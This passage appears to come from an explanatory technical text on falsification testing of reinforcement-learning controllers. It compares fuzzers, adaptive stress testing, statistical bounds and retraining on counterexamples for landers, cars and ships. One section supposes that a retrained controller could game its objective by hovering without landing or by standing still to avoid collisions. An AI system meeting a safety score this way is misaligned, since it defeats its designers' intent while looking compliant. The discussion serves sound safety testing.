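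Whether QDFuzz beats random testing on the walker therefore depends on whether the budget is measured in hours or simulations. For a lander whose simulation takes ten minutes, the time spent choosing the next test hardly matters, so crashes per test is the better measure. In CARLA, where simulation is slow, each method ran about 1,900 to 2,400 tests, and three of the five fuzzers found more crashes than random testing. But the results varied widely between runs. MDPFuzz averaged 291 crashes with a standard deviation of about 160, so its lead over random testing is uncertain.

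The agents were also fairly easy to make fail. Kang and colleagues chose agents with low failure rates, but these still failed in 1.1, 1.6 and 7.2 per cent of random tests. At those rates, random testing would find a first failure within about 90 tests on average, even for the most reliable agent. Guidance ought to matter most for agents that fail much less often, like the humanoid described earlier, which fell about once in 110,000 episodes. The results don't show what would happen with such an agent.

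### Many crashes or many faults?

Suppose a search finds 500 descents in which the lander is too fast near the ground, and the altimeter reads too high in all of them. These 500 counterexamples probably have one cause. The engineer would learn more about the controller from a second search that finds only three violations, one caused by an altimeter error, one by a late gust and one by a heavy payload.

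The crash counts in the table don't make this distinction. Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as different if either the starting input or the trajectory differs, so a tiny change in the starting position can add another crash to the total. CureFuzz's count of 1,000 on the walker is also suspicious because it was the same in all five runs and equals the number of starting inputs. CureFuzz discards inputs aggressively, so it may have stopped using each one after its first crash.

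The clustering ranks the methods differently. In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes but only two kinds in every run, while random testing found about six kinds and G-Model about ten. Kang and colleagues examined four of the walker's crashes, two from each of two groups, and found that the robot fell forwards in one group and backwards in the other. The groups can therefore correspond to real differences in behaviour. But the measure is coarse, because 20 of the 36 scores for the variety of crash trajectories and of the inputs that caused them, across all methods and all three tasks, were exactly 2.0.

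The methods also found crashes from almost entirely different starting inputs, so Kang and colleagues recommend combining methods, for example MDPFuzz for quantity and QDFuzz for variety.

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach behind QDFuzz in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on the simulated lunar lander and other tasks. They varied the initial push on the craft in two directions and described each landing by its horizontal position and vertical speed at first contact. They divided the possible combinations of position and speed into a 50 by 50 grid. An algorithm called MAP-Elites keeps the run with the lowest reward in each cell and makes small changes to the saved runs to produce new tests. It therefore searches for many types of bad landing rather than the single worst one.

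With 5,000 tests and ten random seeds, MAP-Elites found up to about three times as many failures as random testing on the lander. Its failures also filled almost three times as many cells. MDPFuzz did no better than random testing on this task. On a simpler task, in which a taxi collects passengers on a grid, MAP-Elites found at most 12 per cent more failures than random testing, and MDPFuzz found 27 per cent fewer.

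But when Mazouni and colleagues compared the final positions and motions of the failed landers instead, the failures from their method were up to 30 per cent closer together than those from random testing. They suggest that the landers first touched down in many different places, then hit the same edge of the terrain as the controller tried to move them to the pad. The first measure counts these as different failures even though they ended in much the same way. For the rule about speed near the ground, the first measure is more useful because it records how fast the lander was descending when it reached the surface. However, it would still put a fast landing caused by a gust and one caused by a faulty altimeter in the same cell if their positions and speeds matched.

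## What follows when a violation is found, and when none is?

A negative score shows that one simulated run broke the formula. Before changing the controller in response, engineers should repeat the run, confirm that its conditions were allowed, find out whether a better controller would have obeyed the rule, and estimate how often such conditions occur. If the search ends without a negative score, the controller may still break the rule in runs that were not simulated.

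### Checking the run

To replay a counterexample, the tester simulates the same w with the same random seed and scores the trajectory with separate software. If the violation disappears when the simulator takes smaller time steps, numerical error probably caused it. In the 2026 competition, the optimiser Part-X reported violations of two fuel-control rules in all ten trials, but the checking program confirmed none of them. Khandait and colleagues don't explain these cases, but they plan to investigate such disagreements and also look for bugs in the checking program.

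Checking that w was within its limits is easy when w is a list of wind speeds, but harder when w describes how another vehicle behaves. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, trained a controller for a ship that must follow the international collision regulations when it meets another ship. Their search steers the other ship, which must also follow the regulations. For example, when that ship has right of way, it must hold its course and speed, so the simulator overrides any swerve that the search generates.

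### Could any controller have avoided it?

Sometimes a short calculation can show that no controller could satisfy the rule from a given start. Suppose again that the lander's engine can slow its descent by at most 2 metres per second squared in still air. Braking from speed v to 0.5 metres per second then takes at least (v² − 0.25)/4 metres. This distance is 3.94 metres when v is 4 metres per second, so a lander that starts at that speed from a height below 4.94 metres will break the rule whatever its controller does. The tester should remove such starts from W.

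Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a car that follows another on a motorway. The car in front must start at least a safe distance ahead:

$$s_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v_f^2-v_l^2}{2a_{\max}}+v_f\,\delta .$$

Here v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading cars, a_max is the maximum deceleration of either car (10 metres per second squared), and δ is a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds. For a car travelling at 30 metres per second behind a car travelling at 20, the safe distance is 34 metres. A controller that starts this far back and still collides could have avoided the collision by braking.

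Conflicting rules can make a violation unavoidable even when physical limits don't. A ship being overtaken must hold its course, but a ship that meets another crossing from the side may have to turn. If both duties apply at once, the ship must break one of the rules. Müller and colleagues therefore limit their search to two ships.

If a system is too complicated for such formulas, the tester can try a second controller under the same conditions, as Kang and colleagues did. If both controllers fail, the question remains unanswered.

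The tester can also keep w fixed and search for a sequence of thrust commands that would have kept the lander within the rule. This search uses advance knowledge of every gust and sensor error, which no controller has. In the altimeter failure described earlier, the resulting commands would start braking 0.2 metres sooner. A controller that reads only the altimeter can't detect the error, but it could avoid the failure by braking 0.2 metres sooner on every descent, which would make landings slightly slower. Other failures might be avoidable only with advance knowledge, and an engineer can't fix those by retraining the controller.

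Mazouni and colleagues describe two methods from automated planning research. One, by Steinmetz and co-authors, uses planning heuristics to look for avoidable failures. The other, by Eniser and co-authors, compares how the controller does on a task and on an easier version of it. If the controller succeeds at the original task but fails at the easier one, it has a bug, because the easier task must be solvable. A lander that touches down gently in a downdraught but too fast in still air would fail this test. The method needs no second controller, but the tester must be sure that the change really makes the task easier. The method also can't classify a failure if the controller fails at every harder version too.

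### Likely failures and adaptive stress testing

A search for the lowest score does not take into account how likely the weather is. Suppose that each of 20 gusts is independently mild with probability 0.94, strong with probability 0.05 or extreme with probability 0.01, and that the search finds two failures. In the first, all 20 gusts are strong and the score is −0.9. In the second, a single extreme gust arrives just before touchdown, the rest are mild, and the score is −0.05. The first sequence has a probability of about one in 10²⁶ and the second about one in 320. Most engineers would want to see the more likely failure first, although its score is much closer to zero.

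Adaptive stress testing looks for failures of this second kind. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and others developed it for aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Like the reinforcement-learning falsifiers described earlier, it trains an adversary that picks a disturbance x_t at each step, but the reward also depends on how probable that disturbance was. A typical total reward for a run is

$$\sum_{t}\log p(x_t\mid s_t)\;+\;\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the run breaks the rule}\\ -K-c\,\rho & \text{if it does not,}\end{cases}$$

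where s_t is the state at step t, and K and c are positive constants. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among runs that break the rule, the likeliest earns the most. In the example, the 20 strong gusts earn −59.9 and the single extreme gust earns −5.8. K has to be large, or the adversary would do better with mild weather and a safe landing. The term cρ guides the adversary before its first success, because a near miss costs less than a comfortable landing.

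Corso and colleagues give a simpler objective for searches that choose the whole sequence x at once, with a cost c(x) such as the robustness score:

$$c'(x)=c(x)-\lambda\,p(x).$$

The tester sets λ to decide how much probability counts relative to severity. The resulting objective may be easier to optimise than the two-part objective described earlier, which changes abruptly once the search finds a violation.

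Even the likeliest failure doesn't give the overall failure rate. In the example, the extreme gust might cause a violation at any of several moments, and the probabilities of all those sequences add up. Testers can estimate the rate by importance sampling. They draw conditions from a distribution q that produces failures more often than the real distribution p, then correct for the difference:

$$P_{\text{fail}}\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\rho_i<0]\,\frac{p(w_i)}{q(w_i)} .$$

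The term 1[ρᵢ < 0] is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If a storm is ten times as common in the tests as in reality, each failure in that storm counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is only as accurate as p, and it can be badly wrong if q almost never produces some important type of failure.

### When the search finds no violation

A search evaluates a finite set of tests, W_tested, out of a much larger set W. The lowest score in the tests cannot be lower than the lowest score in W:

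$$\min_{w\in W_{\text{tested}}}\rho(\varphi,\xi(w))\ \ge\ \min_{w\in W}\rho(\varphi,\xi(w)).$$

A safety proof needs the right-hand side to be positive, and a positive left-hand side doesn't imply that. For example, random testing never broke the rule for the car with the speed limit of 120, but a language model broke it with its first simulation.

If 1,500 independent random tests find no violation, the 3/ε rule from the beginning gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.2 per cent, provided that the tester drew the conditions from the distribution that matters. A guided search chooses each test based on earlier results, so the same calculation doesn't apply to its 1,500 runs. Those runs may be better evidence, since the search is designed to find failures, but quantifying that evidence requires further assumptions, such as those that the theorem of Ghosh and colleagues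 makes about the smoothness of the margins.

### Part-X and the size of the failing region

Part-X estimates the share of W's volume that leads to violations and reports 95 per cent confidence bounds on it. It divides W into regions and fits a Gaussian process to the scores in each. If the fit doesn't show whether a region is safe, Part-X runs more simulations and divides the region further. The method assumes only that the score is locally continuous, so it allows for jumps such as the one between a lander that rocks back upright and one that topples.

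The competition gave Part-X a budget of up to 2,000 simulations. These are some of its results:

| Rule | Inputs | Trials in which Part-X found a violation | Bounds on failing share | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: engine stays below 4,750 rpm | free | 10 of 10 | 9.5% to 18.0% | random testing: 10 of 10 |
| Car: speed stays below 120 | free | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0.07% | random testing: none |
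| Car: second gear stays engaged for 2.5 s | prescribed | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | random testing: 10 of 10 |
| Five cars: gaps stay above 7.5 | prescribed | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | random testing: 6 of 10 |
| Five cars: a 5 s period with a gap of at least 8 begins within every 30 s | free | none | 0 to 0 | ForeSee: 8 of 10 |
| Steam condenser: pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 | prescribed | none | 0 to 0.0027% | none |

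Based on the earlier random tests, roughly one input in eight seems to break the engine-speed rule. That share is well inside the bounds in the first row, which is encouraging.

The upper bound of zero in the third row can't be right. Random testing found a violation of the second-gear rule after about 74 simulations on average, so more than 1 per cent of inputs fail, and Part-X itself found violations of the rule in every trial. The fourth row has the same contradiction. A likely reason is that the bounds come from the fitted models, which can smooth over a narrow failing region even when a simulation has landed in it. Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse the bounds in depth.

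This matters most for the steam condenser, whose controller is a neural network. A failing share below 0.0027 per cent would be a strong result, but the errors elsewhere in the table make it hard to trust. Even a correct bound would measure volume, not probability, so a region with 0.001 per cent of the volume could contain the most common weather at the landing site.

### Bounds from sampled trajectories

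*pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) uses random trajectories to obtain bounds on the score. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct", or "pac", which allows for two types of error. A share ε of trajectories may fall outside the bounds, and there is a probability β that the sample was so unrepresentative that the statement about ε is false.

Their method works as follows:

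1. Simulate N trajectories, with initial states and disturbances drawn independently from a fixed distribution. For each time step, fit a set, such as an ellipsoid, around the states reached.
2. Simulate M new trajectories and count how many leave these sets. The count, M and β determine ε.
3. For each predicate and time step, calculate the lowest and highest margin anywhere in the set.
4. Combine these intervals with the usual minima and maxima to get an interval for the whole formula.

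Suppose the lander's height at one moment is between 0.8 and 1.1 metres and its speed is between 0.3 and 0.45. The height margin h − 1 is then between −0.2 and 0.1, and the speed margin 0.5 − v is between 0.05 and 0.2. The larger of the two is between 0.05 and 0.2, so the lander obeys the rule at that moment for every height and speed in these ranges. If the final interval for the formula includes both positive and negative numbers, the result is inconclusive.

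Write [a, b] for the final interval. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\Big(\Pr\big[\rho(\varphi,\xi)\in[a,b]\big]\ge 1-\varepsilon\Big)\ \ge\ 1-\beta .$$

The inner probability concerns a new trajectory, and the outer one concerns the sample that the tester happened to draw.

Krasowski and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with a conventional controller. Over five seconds, the quadrotor had to stay below 1.5 metres, stay above 0.85 metres after the first second, and never move fast and rotate fast at the same time. With N and M both 1,500 and β set to one in a billion, the score interval was 0.035 to 0.1305 and ε was 0.0912. At least 90.88 per cent of flights therefore satisfy the rule, with only a tiny chance that an unrepresentative sample makes this bound wrong.

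A direct method skips the ellipsoids, takes the range of scores from 1,500 flights, and checks it on another 1,500. It gave a narrower interval than pacSTL, 0.0631 to 0.1195, and a smaller ε of 0.0222. But pacSTL's sets describe the system rather than one rule, so an engineer who changes a height limit can recalculate the interval in 0.4 seconds without new flights. The direct method takes 6.6 seconds, most of it spent on simulation.

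A guarantee that at most 9 per cent of flights fall outside the interval is weak for a safety case. The true share is probably far smaller, since another 150,000 simulated flights all stayed inside. But with β at one in a billion, even a sample of 1,500 flights that all stayed inside could not bring ε below about 1.4 per cent. The guarantee also assumes that real disturbances follow the same distribution as the simulated ones, and it covers only the sampled moments, which were 0.25 seconds apart. Trajectories from a falsifier can't serve as the sample, because the falsifier selected them for their low scores.

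### Retraining on counterexamples

Once engineers have a valid, avoidable and reasonably likely failure, they will usually want to retrain the controller. Writing θ for the network's weights, the ideal is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{w\in W}\ \rho\big(\varphi,\xi_\theta(w)\big).$$

The inner problem, falsification, is to find the worst conditions for a given controller. The outer problem is to choose the controller that performs best under its own worst conditions. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a black-box simulator, so practical methods search for a few failures of the current controller, add them to the training conditions, train for a while and search again. They repeat the search because a change that fixes one failure can cause another. Training usually maximises an ordinary reward rather than the robustness score.

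Wang and colleagues tested this approach on two systems that control a simulated car's speed. A braking assistant must avoid hitting the car in front, and an adaptive cruise control must also keep a safe distance and a sensible speed. The formal rule for both was that the car must never collide or drive backwards. The falsifier controlled the starting position, initial speed and acceleration of the car in front. It used the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of settings from a probability distribution, keeps those with the lowest scores, shifts the distribution towards them and repeats.

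They compared three ways of training, all based on proximal policy optimisation. One used only recorded traffic from German motorways. Another added an adversary that was itself a reinforcement-learning agent, rewarded whenever the controller lost reward. The last added the falsifier instead, which supplied ten new scenarios every ten training rounds. They trained ten controllers in each way and tested them on 28,037 recorded drives held back from training and on the same number of random ones. The table gives the average collision rates:

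| Training | Braking, recorded drives | Braking, random drives | Cruise, recorded drives | Cruise, random drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 4.59% | 6.05% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Learned adversary | 2.70% | 3.59% | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| Falsifier | 0.015% | 0.025% | 0 | 0 |

The braking collisions fell by a factor of more than 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the learned adversary did worse than the falsifier because it seeks low rewards, which aren't necessarily dangerous. That can't explain the braking results, where the controller loses reward only by colliding or reversing. More likely, the learned adversary got no signal until it caused a collision or a reversal, while the falsifier could follow a graded score towards a collision.

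None of the final tests was adversarial, and the paper doesn't report another falsification search on the finished controllers. Zero collisions in 28,037 drives supports a collision rate below about one in 9,300 for similar traffic, but doesn't show whether a new search would still find a failure.

### Better on average, same worst case

Falsification isn't the only way to guide retraining. Sakano, An and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, propose that a regulator, who can't see inside the controller, scores recorded runs against STL rules and tells the designer which rules need work. The designer then changes the reward and retrains. They tried this with a learned driver in the video game *Mario Kart* and a small wheeled robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows the share of runs that satisfied each rule:

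| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kart: stay below the speed limit | 30% | 83% |
| Kart: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% |
| Kart: don't accelerate in a sharp turn | 87% | 95% |
| Robot: no long, sharp turns | 9% | 36% |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Robot: don't linger near an obstacle | 45% | 67% |

The average gain is 39.5 percentage points. The abstract gives 43.8, which matches a caption that lists the turning rule's gain as 53 points instead of 27.

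The robot's first controller was deliberately undertrained, and no comparison group trained for longer without the regulator's feedback, so extra training alone might account for some of the improvement. The regulator also scored ordinary runs and did not search for bad ones. Sakano and colleagues say they don't address rare events.

Retraining did not improve the worst score for either rule. For the rule about accelerating in turns, the worst score was −2.14 both before and after. Violations became rarer, but the average score of those that remained fell from −1.56 to −2.13. For the track rule, the worst score stayed at −19. That score may not measure how far or for how long the kart left the track, because the reported averages fit a score with only two values, +1 for a pass and −19 for any violation.

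### Can the score rise without the controller becoming safer?

A lander retrained to maximise its worst score could learn to hover at 1.2 metres and never land, because hovering there scores better than landing correctly. Any rule with an "if" part can be satisfied vacuously in this way, by never making the "if" part true.

A similar doubt applies to Wang and colleagues' braking results. Their braking assistant receives −1 for a collision or for reversing and 0 otherwise, so a car that stops and stays still earns the highest possible total. The paper doesn't report how far the cars travelled. The doubt applies less to the cruise control, because it loses reward for driving slower than the car in front, and the version trained with the falsifier still earned slightly more reward than the others.

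Avoiding a rule's condition can be legitimate. A robot that keeps away from obstacles satisfies the rule about not lingering near them, and that is probably what the regulator wanted. To judge such cases, an engineer needs to know how often the condition arose, how often the controller then obeyed the rule, and whether it still completed its task.

Müller and colleagues report all three. Their rule says that if a ship is on course for a possible collision for at least 60 seconds, it must turn clearly within 75 seconds and remove the danger within 150. Their search scores the two halves of the rule separately. It first tries to produce such an encounter, then looks for a violation. They ran the search 16 times per training round, with up to 320 simulations each time.

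They trained controllers with three different search methods and compared them with a baseline that trained on random encounters. The comparison was demanding, because they tuned the training settings for the baseline over 90 runs and reused them unchanged for the others. The table shows averages over ten random seeds on 10,000 random scenarios, the kind on which the baseline had trained:

| | Baseline | Retrained on counterexamples |
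|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3% to 46.7% |
| Met an encounter to which the rule applied | 21.0% | 33.1% to 37.6% |
| Obeyed the rule in those encounters | 78.3% | 89.2% to 90.0% |
| Obeyed the rule, counting runs without an encounter | 95.7% | 96.3% to 96.6% |

The retrained ships broke the rule about half as often per encounter. They did not achieve this by avoiding encounters, since they had more of them. Because of these additional encounters, the violation rate per voyage hardly changed, falling from 4.3 per cent to between 3.4 and 3.7 per cent. The ships also reached their goal much less often. Müller and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between obeying the rules and reaching the goal, and in their example voyages the retrained ship makes larger evasive turns.

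On 10,000 scenarios taken from the falsifiers' searches, the pattern reversed. The baseline met an encounter in 66.1 per cent of them and the retrained ships in only 47 to 50 per cent, so here avoidance may explain part of the improvement. Better behaviour during encounters contributed more. The baseline broke the rule in 42 per cent of these scenarios and the retrained ships in about 13 per cent. Fewer encounters alone would have lowered the baseline's rate to about 32 per cent, and better behaviour alone would have lowered it to about 18 per cent.

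This calculation assumes that the encounters were equally hard for the retrained ships and the baseline, but the retrained ships may have avoided the hardest ones. They had also trained on scenarios from the same searches as the tests, so some of the tests may have been familiar. The random scenarios are a fairer test of whether the retrained ships learned to give way. In those scenarios, they gave way more reliably than the baseline but completed far fewer voyages.
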